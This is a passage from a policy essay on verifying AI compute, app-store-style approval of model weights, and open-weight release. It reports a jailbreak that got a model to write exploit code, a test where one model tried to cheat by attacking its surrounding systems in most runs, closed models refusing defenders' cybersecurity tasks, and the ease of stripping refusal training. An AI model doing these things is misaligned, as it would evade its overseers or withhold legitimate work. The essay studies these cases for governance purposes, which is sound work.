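The proof also depends on how well the program was reviewed. If the approved program counts operations wrongly, the hardware will sign the wrong total. If the measurement leaves out settings or launch options, an operator can change what the program does without changing the hash. According to Gloria Z, Trail of Bits, a security firm that audited Meta's WhatsApp service, stressed the problem of incomplete measurements. An attacker might also alter the program after it has started, since the basic measurement covers only the launch.

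People also need to know that the running program came from the code the reviewer read. This requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same code gets a program with the same hash. In late 2025, perfectforward found that neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds for their private clouds, and that Google hadn't published its source code. A reviewer in a vetting scheme could insist on reproducible builds more easily than a phone company's customers can, by compiling the program and refusing to approve any other version.

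The hardest gap to close is undeclared computing. A signed report covers only one protected environment, and the machine's operator could start another beside it with different software. Gloria Z imagines a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, whose owner secretly diverts 1% of them. She estimates that the diverted GPUs would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. More precisely, it would take 116 days at full speed and about 290 at 40% utilisation.

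An honest cloud provider can largely prevent this, because it controls the machines and can require a report from every chip it rents out. The problem is much worse when an AI developer owns the data center and reports on itself. An inspector would then have to compare the declared jobs with the building's power use and network traffic. Gloria Z also describes surprise tests that a GPU can pass only by responding too quickly to have loaded the declared model after the test began. Inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen declared jobs. She considers tightly limiting undeclared compute an unsolved problem.

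### How mature the hardware is

In July 2023, the H100 became the first GPU to support confidential computing. elsiejang1 reports that the H100 protects its memory by controlling access rather than by encryption, and that chips of its generation don't support confidential computing for large-scale training. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts traffic between GPUs and is beginning to remove that limit. The drug company would therefore need newer chips than the H100s that many clouds still rent out.

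elsiejang1 reviewed public documents early in 2026 and found that only Nvidia's AI chips had confidential computing built in, while AMD's and Amazon's depended on the main processor or the surrounding system for it. A Google representative said at an October 2025 workshop that Google's chips didn't support confidential computing yet, but a month later Google described a hardened platform for these chips with privacy and security "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment). Both statements may be true, since "comparable" is a weaker claim than built-in protection.

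Researchers have repeatedly found ways for other software on the same machine to infer protected data, and manufacturers have fixed many of these flaws with updates. Physical access is a greater danger. According to perfectforward, researchers in 2025 broke Nvidia's, AMD's and Intel's protections with equipment costing less than $1,000. AMD and Nvidia exclude at least some physical attacks from what their products are meant to withstand.

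How much this matters depends on who wants to cheat. The drug company has no physical access to the chips it rents, so it would find it hard to falsify the FLOP count by tampering with them. The provider does have access, so the company's research is less safe from the provider than the encryption suggests. A developer with its own data center has both physical access and a reason to falsify the count. Attestation is therefore fairly good evidence about a rented job but weak evidence about a developer's own machines, unless someone independent guards them.

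Everyone also has to trust the chip companies. Whoever controls the keys that Nvidia, AMD or Intel use to certify their chips could in principle forge a report for any software, without having a chip. Requiring signatures from two companies, as Apple does for the most sensitive components, would make forgery harder. But all three chip companies are American, and a rival government might suspect that the US government could pressure several of them at once. The hardware may soon be good enough for checks between a provider and its customers, but it isn't yet a basis for a treaty between states that expect each other to cheat.

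### Privacy objections and safeguards

Attestation can hide what is in a job, but the scheme would still create records about customers. Under the customer checks that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, cloud companies would have had to report the expected size of a foreign customer's training run, its start and end dates, details of the model, and the customer's security practices, including past breaches (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*). A competitor could use the size and dates to guess when a new model was coming, and a hacker would be interested in the past breaches.

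Foreign customers had further reasons to worry. Three American companies held about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure at the time, so they were hard to avoid. French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could reinforce American dominance. Allison and Triolo compare the likely reaction to the plans with the French backlash against the CLOUD Act of 2018, which made it easier for US courts to obtain data from servers abroad.

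The suspicion has some basis. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used foreign intelligence law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese companies to help the state's intelligence services when told to. European judges have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because the agreements didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough.

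Critics also fear that monitoring will spread. Once a company stores records, a court or an agency can demand them for purposes no one had in mind when collection began. perfectforward cites the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, in which OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats. He also doubts that a provider that can see messages meeting certain criteria will keep those criteria unchanged. Attestation offers some protection, since changing the criteria changes the software's hash. If the provider had to publish every version of the software in a log like Apple's, outsiders could at least see that something had changed.

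Heim and colleagues answer these objections mainly by limiting records to coarse billing data on the small number of customers above a high compute threshold. More detailed measurements need more care, because some of the counters built into chips can reveal secrets from the data a job is processing. A provider that takes such measurements should delete them once it has answered its question about the job, and keep only the chip-hours and identity documents for a fixed period.

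Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider report a customer to the government only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. If officials needed a warrant to get detailed records, they would have to justify each demand to a judge. This would reassure American customers more than foreign ones, because US surveillance law gives foreigners abroad much weaker protection.

It would be better for foreign customers to report to their own governments. Allison and Triolo describe such an arrangement, as do Heim and colleagues. A French company renting from an American cloud would notify France of a large training run, and the cloud company would confirm only that the customer had done so. France could then share selected information with the United States under agreed rules. The United States would have to trust France to pass on anything alarming, and the two governments would still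 need a rule for customers from countries outside the agreement. The remote access rule took the opposite approach, using ownership checks abroad to serve American export law.

Confidential computing strengthens these safeguards because a provider can't hand over data it can't read. A government could still demand the customer's name and bills, or order the provider to install software that leaks data. In the drug company's case, the altered software would have a different hash, so the company's server wouldn't release the key. The order would stop the job without exposing the research.

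## Approving models the way an app store approves apps

Attestation lets a compute provider learn which program ran on its machines, but someone still has to decide which models may run. The scheme's third rule gives that job to an approver that works like Apple's App Store. Apple controls what runs on iPhones by testing each app and building the phones to run only code it has signed. AI chips or clouds could copy the signature check fairly well, but the testing is much harder to copy because no agreed test shows that a model is safe.

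### From registration to appeal

A developer registers with Apple and accepts a contract that lets Apple close their account if they break it. The developer then submits a finished app, which Apple reviews against published guidelines and signs if it passes. Apple uses both people and AI for the review, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026).

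A digital signature depends on two matching keys. Apple keeps one secret and builds the other into every iPhone. To sign an app, Apple computes a hash of its files and combines the hash with the secret key. The phone computes the hash again from the files it received and uses its key to check that the signature matches the hash. If anyone has altered the app, the check fails, and nobody can make a new valid signature without the secret key.

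The phone has to apply this check at every stage. Its processor starts only an operating system that Apple has signed, and that system refuses unsigned apps. Developers can still test unfinished apps on a small number of registered phones, and AI researchers would need a similar exception. A commenter on *What if we enforced AI model safety at the level of GPUs*, the August 2026 forum proposal, points out that nobody has published a way around these protections on a recent iPhone with current software, although many people want one.

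| Step | App store | Counterpart for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer gives an identity and accepts a contract | The developer passes a customer check |
| Submission | The developer uploads the app | The developer submits the weights, or their hash, with test results |
| Review | Apple checks the app against its guidelines | The approver tests for dangerous abilities |
| Signing | Apple signs the app | The approver signs the hash and adds it to an allow-list |
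| Loading | The phone refuses unsigned apps | The chip or cloud refuses unsigned weights |
| Update | Apple reviews the new version | The approver reviews the new weights |
| Removal | Apple withdraws the app from the store | The approver strikes the model from the allow-list |
| Appeal | The developer asks Apple to reconsider | The developer asks the approver or an independent panel |

Removing a model is harder than removing an app. Apple can stop new downloads from its store, but an approver can't send an offline chip notice that a model has been withdrawn. The essay Keep the Future Human describes chips that allow only a certain amount of training or inference before the user must ask for permission again. If that amount were small enough, a withdrawn model would stop running soon after the approver stopped renewing permission.

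### The forum designs

The contributor who proposed allow-lists in the 2025 EA Forum thread wanted to put them on the GPU. A GPU whose list was more than a few days old would need an internet connection to keep working. Developers would register under stricter rules than Apple's, closer to Nintendo's rules for Switch game developers. Chip makers would take a commission of up to 15–30% from companies that charge for their models, such as OpenAI. The commission would give chip makers a reason to cooperate, but also market power over every AI company and an interest in approving popular models.

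The contributor would have approved only tools that answer questions or do narrow tasks, not agents. This rule would exclude the coding agents that leading companies now sell. It would also be hard to enforce through a list of approved weights, because the same weights can answer questions in a chat window or operate a computer, depending largely on the software around them.

The August 2026 proposal is mainly a response to open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and watch for misuse, but those protections don't carry over when someone else downloads the weights. Under the proposal, CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, would check each model for a safety certificate before loading it. New GPUs usually work only with recent versions of CUDA, so a very large future model would have to pass the check to run efficiently. People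 could still use older GPUs, at a higher cost.

The author built a proof of concept using AMD's trusted execution environment, because CUDA is closed-source, but thought the bigger obstacles were economic. Nvidia profits from selling as many chips as it can, so it has little reason to limit what they run. porby (2023), in *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, was more hopeful. Nvidia already uses driver licensing to make data-center customers buy its more expensive products, and porby expected the company to accept even burdensome regulation if the rules kept competitors out.

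Both proposals need the hardware to recognise a model, but a GPU receives blocks of numbers from whatever program its owner runs, whereas a phone receives an app as one package with one signature. A cloud provider could make this easier by requiring customers to use an approved loading program, which would check the model's signature before opening the weights. Attestation would then prove that the customer had used that program.

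### What a certificate can prove

The August proposal compares its safety certificate to the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. An organisation such as Let's Encrypt issues these after checking that the applicant controls the web address. Usually it gives the applicant a random code to place on the site or in the address records, then checks for it. Software can handle the whole process in a few seconds because it only has to detect whether the code is present.

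Even so, the certificate is weaker evidence than the analogy requires. A browser uses it to set up an encrypted connection with the holder of that address, but a criminal who registers a misspelled version of a bank's address can get a valid certificate for it. The August author describes web certificates as evidence that a site handles data safely, but they don't cover what the site does with the data it receives.

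The author concedes that a model has no equivalent of the random code. A tester can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to perform the task. If the model fails, the tester learns much less, because a different prompt or better tools might reveal the ability. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British security think tank RUSI, notes that developers acknowledge these limits. Many of their tests use harmless stand-ins for the real task, and the results vary with chance and with the tools the model can use.

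As a substitute, the author suggests certifying integrity, meaning that the weights are exactly those the original developer released. An approver can check this reliably by comparing hashes, but would then be relying on the developer's judgement. The author assumes that AI companies generally release models with decent safeguards, but a model released without any would qualify for the same certificate.

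### The fine-tuning problem

An integrity certificate would also block most ways people adapt models. Fine-tuning a model changes its hash, and so does compressing it to fit on a smaller machine, even when its answers hardly change. Each version would need its own approval before an approved chip would load it.

The August author worried that this would stop researchers and hobbyists from running harmless versions, and suggested covering only very powerful models, for example those at or above Anthropic's ASL-3 level. That would spare most users. But ASL-3 is part of Anthropic's own safety policy, so someone else would have to decide which of its competitors' models are equally powerful. A developer could also take a model just below the threshold and fine-tune it until it exceeded the threshold.

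The approver might try to accept variants that differ only slightly from an approved model. The distance between the two sets of weights is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how the model's behavior has changed. A small change might stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, whereas teaching it Danish might take a larger one.

Some fine-tuning doesn't alter the approved file at all. The developer stores the changes in a separate file called an adapter, and the software adds them when it runs the model. Suppose one layer of a model contains a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights. A common kind of adapter describes the change to that table as the product of two thin tables, here 16 numbers wide:

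Original table: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 numbers

Adapter: 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, or about 0.4% as many

An adapter can change a model's behavior without changing the original file, so the file still passes the hash check. An allow-list would therefore have to include adapters, and the loading program would have to refuse any that the approver hadn't signed.

All these variants would need reviewers. If developers submitted 100,000 a year and one tester spent five working days on each, the approver would need about 2,270 testers working 220 days a year. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 9,100,620 reviewed submissions for the year, or about 25,000 a day, but Apple can only handle that many because it spends little time on each.

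### One fine-tuned model at every step

In an invented example, a Norwegian company protects the software that electricity companies use to control their networks. It fine-tunes an approved open-weight model on several thousand old bug reports to make it better at finding flaws. The company wants to run the fine-tuned model on eight rented GPUs.

Registration is sound because a customer check can establish who the company is and who owns it. Submission is also manageable because the approver can record the hash of the new weights and check the original model's hash against its list. The company could omit some training data from its description, but an attested training run would make that difficult.

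The approver has no sound basis for a decision at the review. Suppose the approver tests the model on 200 known flaws. The original model found 90 and the new one finds 120. Both defenders and attackers want this improvement. There is no accepted standard for deciding whether 120 is too many, or whether a model that passes this test might do much better with tools the testers didn't try. The company's good intentions don't settle the matter either, because a thief could use the model file just as well.

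If the approver approves the model, signing the file and checking it when it is loaded are mechanical steps. The signature shows that the approver accepted this exact file, and the cloud's loading program can confirm that the company is using it.

A month later, the company retrains the model on 300 new bug reports. The approver has no sound basis for choosing between a full review, a short one and none, because nobody knows how much retraining it takes to make a model dangerous. If the company retrains every week, fully reviewing each version would mean 52 reviews a year.

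Then an outside researcher finds a prompt that makes the model write working code that exploits one flaw. Removing the model from the list is technically simple, but electricity companies may be relying on it to protect their networks. The approver has no agreed way to weigh the loss of that protection against the danger. If the Norwegian company appeals, a panel can check whether the approver gave notice and followed its own procedure. But the panel can't judge whether the decision was right without the standard that the approver also lacked when it reviewed the model.

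### How well app review works

Apple rejected 2,093,244 of the submissions it reviewed in 2025, or 23%. In 2024, it rejected 1,931,400 of 7,771,599, or about 25%, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*. In 2025 Apple also approved 387,087 submissions that it had earlier rejected.

Most rejections have little to do with danger. Apple cited its performance guidelines, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished features, 1,354,418 times. It cited its safety guidelines 151,159 times, in about 7% of rejected submissions. A reviewer can often spot a crash by opening the app, so the high rejection rate doesn't show that a similar process would catch dangerous AI models.

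Apple also approves some bad apps. In 2025 it removed 166,899 apps from the store, 90,608 of them for fraud. Some of those may have been legitimate when Apple approved them and changed later, for example by loading different content from the developer's server. Another 72,271 removals came from a clean-up of outdated apps.

Developers appealed 26,305 removals and got 423 apps back, a success rate of 1.6%. Apple says most of these appeals concern illegal or fraudulent apps, which would explain why so few succeed, but an outsider can't check this from the totals. EU law gives developers a separate complaint route, but Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* counts only 48 complaints in the year to July 2025. Apple took about four days on average to process them.

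The clearest test of app review involves AI apps that undress people in photographs. Apple and Google both ban them, but in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 47 in Apple's store and 55 in Google's (*Broken Promises*). People had downloaded them more than 705 million times, according to People of Color in Tech (2026), which also reports that Apple removed 28 after hearing from the group and CNBC. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* reports that Apple had rated some as suitable for children as young as four.

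The group searched both stores again that spring with terms such as "nudify" and "deepfake". The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that 18 of the 46 apps it tested from Apple's store and 20 of the 49 from Google's could undress a woman in a photo. Those shares apply only to apps that turned up in such searches. But Indicator reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown universities tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores and could make fake nudes of people without their consent with 109 of them. Another 16 refused only some attempts. Most of the 155 apps advertise harmless fun.

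These were easy cases for a reviewer, because the rule was clear and a tester needed only a few photographs. The stores also earn a share of what users pay in such apps, so strict enforcement would cost them money. An approver of AI models would have to apply vaguer rules and run much harder tests, and under the 2025 forum plan it would have the same financial reason to be lenient.

App stores find it harder still to act against a general-purpose AI system. In January 2026, after people used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in images on the social network X, campaigners pressed Apple and Google to remove the Grok and X apps. Engadget found that both stores still offered Grok at the end of the month. Removing it would have cut off every user, including those who used it only for harmless tasks such as writing emails. Sites for sharing AI models offer little guidance either,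 since they mostly let users publish without prior approval and deal with complaints afterwards.

Governments also use app stores for purposes unrelated to safety. Apple removed 2,045 apps at governments' demand in 2025, 1,213 of them in Russia. The 39 apps removed in the United States all belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance, and Apple restored them in February 2025 after an executive order. Heise's *Apple's App Store transparency report* counts 1,131 apps removed in China in 2024 for lacking a game license. Governments could use an AI allow-list in a similar way.

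Chips that restrict their own use have a poor precedent. In 2021 Nvidia began selling graphics cards that limited mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum to about half speed, and by May 2022 miners had software that restored full speed on most of them.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government came closest to acting as an approver of AI models in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners defending computer systems.

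On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the order gave no details of the security concern. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The researchers used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

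Anthropic said that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company has a strong interest in getting its product back, but its claim matters to any approver, because suspending a new model does little to stop attackers if older models on the market can do the same thing. The Record reported that more than 100 cybersecurity professionals opposed the order in an open letter.

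Testing before release didn't prevent the dispute. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic suspects no company can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. If that is right, an approver that required perfect resistance would have to refuse every frontier model.

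To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the reported technique. The classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and sends those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but it also blocks harmless coding work more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

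The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) notes that Anthropic left the core model unchanged when it restored Fable 5. An allow-list of weights therefore probably could not have distinguished the suspended Fable 5 from the repaired one, or either from Mythos 5. The products differed in the classifiers on Anthropic's servers and in who was allowed to use them. Approval of such models would have to cover those safeguards and access rules, and the approver would have to check that they stayed in place.

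Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a draft scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find the technique. A shared scale would have helped the approver in the Norwegian example decide whether to remove the model, but someone would still have to choose the score at which to remove a model.

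### GPT-6 Astra and access by user

OpenAI instead restricted GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous abilities to chosen users. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the classification on 1 September. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

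There is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of writing attack code for known flaws. Because some of that test might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. While solving it, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-directed tests, Astra broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

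The evidence for Astra's safeguards is weaker. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, such as classifiers, may stop many of the rest. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how Astra behaves in situations OpenAI didn't think to test.

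OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran these tests and decided for itself that the remaining risk was acceptable. It first gave the advanced cyber features to a small group that includes the US government and operators of critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations, according to Fortune (2026). Others were to get the features later through Daybreak, its program for vetted defenders. In November it released a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Daybreak customers, with extra identity checks.

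This is a better answer for the Norwegian company than simply approving or rejecting its model. If the danger depends on who uses an ability, it makes sense to vet the user. But the method works only while the weights stay on servers that the developer or a trusted cloud provider controls. It also excludes legitimate users. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports security researchers' complaints that the limits disadvantage them against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

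### A certificate for what people can check

An approver could honestly certify narrower claims than that a model is safe. The certificate could identify the developer and the exact weights, list the tests and their results, and describe the safeguards and access rules. An outside assessor can verify all of that, and a protected environment can sign the test scores. The approver could also examine how the developer works, for example whether it has staff on call to handle newly reported jailbreaks. Such checks would suit the company-wide rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour.

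The compute provider would refuse to run a frontier model without this certificate. The approver could withhold it if tests were missing, or if testing had found a dangerous ability that the developer hadn't restricted access to. Developers would need to know the criteria in advance. RUSI criticises a US executive order of 2 June 2026 on this point, because the order asks developers to give the government an early look at models above a certain threshold but keeps that threshold classified. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand information and test models under powers set out in published law.

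Such a rule would be much less ambitious than the forum proposals, since a model with an accurate certificate might still be dangerous. It would be workable because it would apply to only a few large developers. The Norwegian company wouldn't need a certificate for its fine-tuned model, but a criminal who fine-tuned the same public weights to attack power networks wouldn't need one either.

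## What to do about models whose weights are public

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on any suitable machine, so the scheme covers only part of such a model's lifecycle. For example, a criminal who fine-tunes public weights may never deal with a compute provider.

| Stage | Where it happens | What the scheme can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A large cluster | Vet the developer and demand security, if the run exceeds the compute threshold |
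| Publication | A download site such as Hugging Face | Nothing, unless the law requires approval first |
| Hosting for others | A vetted cloud | Refuse the model or require filters, if the provider knows which model it is |
| Fine-tuning | A few rented or privately owned chips | Usually nothing, because the job is too small |
| Private use | The user's own machines | Nothing |

Even at the training stage, the current thresholds miss many open models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that three strong Chinese open-weight models from the winter of 2025–26, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, each took between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is roughly half the EU threshold and a twentieth of the American one. The remote access rule could cover such a run in a Malaysian data center, but only because the developer is Chinese.

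The French company Mistral trained its open-weight Mistral Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own data centers, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. A 90-day run on those chips at 40% utilisation would use about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but less than a third of the American one. Because Mistral runs the cluster itself, the scheme would apply only if it counted developers with their own clusters as compute providers, as Heim and colleagues wanted.

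### A trillion weights on eight chips

Mistral published the weights on 29 October 2026, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives the model's size as 1.05 trillion parameters, which is another word for weights. Storing each one in 4 bits, half a byte, takes:

1.05 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 525 × 10⁹ bytes, or 525 GB

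The model's official 4-bit version is about 610 GB, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). That is larger than four bits per weight would suggest, partly because the format also stores a scaling number for every small group of weights. The model fits on one server with eight 80 GB chips, which has 640 GB of memory, but this leaves only about 30 GB for the text the model is working on. Mistral recommends four newer chips with more memory each.

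The model uses only about 52 billion of its weights to produce each token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the set changes with each token and all the weights have to stay loaded.

A server with eight H100s has about 1% of the 758 H100s at which the remote access rule begins to apply. A Chinese company could rent 94 such servers in one foreign data center, each running its own copy of the model, and stay under the limit. A training threshold does not count inference. Even if it did, eight H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation would perform about 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the American threshold.

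Some users don't need a server. According to Spider's Web, Hugging Face's team ran a more compressed version on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. *Mistral Large 4*, a guide by Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions, describes one that should fit in 256 GB. Unsloth says it keeps 91% of the original's accuracy at choosing the next token. Small errors can add up over a long task, so the loss may matter more for an agent than for a chatbot.

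Smaller models are also catching up with larger ones. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, scored 42 on a general index, compared with 38 for the preview version of Mistral Large 4. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3-Flash's weights would take up about 160 GB. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

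### How far open models lag behind

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average. It combines many tests into one score and measures the lag from when a closed model first reached the open model's score. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, about five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro became the first closed model to pass that level in November 2025. The plausible range for Kimi K2.6's score is 148 to 159, so the average is more reliable than any single comparison.

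*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI gives the network results less weight because it used fewer networks than short tasks.

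AISI warns that its figures cover only cyber abilities. They also don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Later evidence is mixed. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American evaluation found Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. In October Epoch AI put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, but it used a different index, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the gap has widened.

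Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that holds for Epoch AI's index, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months. But people who run private tests often use outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and faults at those hosts can make an open model look worse than it is.

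The lag roughly limits how long a restriction on a closed model can keep an ability out of circulation. For example, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber features to chosen users in September 2026. If AISI's range held, an open model with similar abilities would appear between January and April 2027. After that, the restriction would mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules, because others could use the open model.

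The lag could lengthen if developers of open models depend on access to closed ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If the committee is right, stricter customer checks at OpenAI and Anthropic would slow their open competitors as well as protect their own models. But a developer that finds the same methods independently would still catch up.

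### The case for open release

In July 2026, 25 technology companies, investors and foundations signed a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". They argue that open weights let small firms compete with the largest developers and let outside researchers look for flaws. The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warning against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

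The backers' motives are partly commercial, as most have business interests in open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. OpenAI signed later, though the New York Times reports that it has privately lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models. But evidence supports the argument about competition. AISI estimated that a long cyber test cost $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and about $85 with comparable closed models.

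Open weights also matter for research and privacy. AISI says some of its safety work requires access to a model's weights. A hospital or ministry that runs a model on its own machines sends no data to the developer, so it doesn't have to trust attestation or a cloud company's promises. Mistral makes this a selling point, saying customers should be able to own and control their AI.

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5, which strengthened the argument that no single company or government should be able to deny everyone access to a model. In Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, Oren Michels, head of the software company Barndoor AI, says that depending on one frontier model makes a product much less reliable. Nobody could have withdrawn GLM-5.2, released around the same time, from customers who had already downloaded it.

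Refusals also affect people defending computer systems. In a cybersecurity test described by Tom's Hardware, Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%. Both closed models declined some of the tasks, so their scores probably reflect refusals more than ability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more.

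### The case for limits

Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, calls Delangue's argument overstated. He tells The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than their victims. For example, a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that researchers had given GLM-5.3 such fixes for the Firefox browser, and that the model had turned them into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. A defender could use the same model to write fixes faster, but users would still be exposed until the update reached them.

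Safeguards inside an open model offer little protection against a determined user. Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. But that figure is for the model as published, and AISI points out that people who have the weights can often remove refusal training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers largely overcame the refusals by asking again.

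The strongest reason to limit the release of model weights is that it can't be undone. If a developer that keeps its weights private discovers a dangerous ability, it can add filters or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can only stop offering new downloads. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* says this would have no practical effect because copies would remain online.

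Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees, want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They fear hidden behaviour and dependence on China, and they also want the United States to build competitive open models of its own. The ban might protect government offices from unreliable models, but it wouldn't stop criminals from using the same models.

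The disagreement between Delangue and Papadatos depends largely on whether a release gives the public a dangerous ability it doesn't already have. If similar open models exist, blocking one more does little for safety and takes a lot away from its users. The case for limits is much stronger when a model would be the first of its kind made public, because a mistake then can't be undone.

### Four responses

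Governments can review models before publication, have cloud hosts screen them, restrict privately owned chips, or leave weights free and improve defences.

| Response | What it could prevent | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | The first public release of a dangerous ability | Developers in countries without a review, and weights already public | Delay for developers and lost openness |
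| Screening by cloud hosts | Misuse of models that hosts offer as a service | Private machines, foreign hosts and small anonymous rentals | Checks on ordinary customers |
| Restrictions on private chips | Some use on owned machines | Old chips and large general-purpose computers | Intrusion on every owner |
| Free weights with better defences | Some of the harm from misuse | Victims who can't adapt in time | Security work for everyone at risk |

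**Review before publication** has barely begun. In August 2026 the White House set up voluntary testing for the most capable American models but left out open-weight ones for now, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). This followed advice from 2024, when a Commerce Department agency found too little evidence for restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks, according to The Decoder's *U.S. government advised not to restrict open-source AI models for now*. Exempting open models is harder to defend today, because testing before release helps most when nobody can fix the model afterwards.

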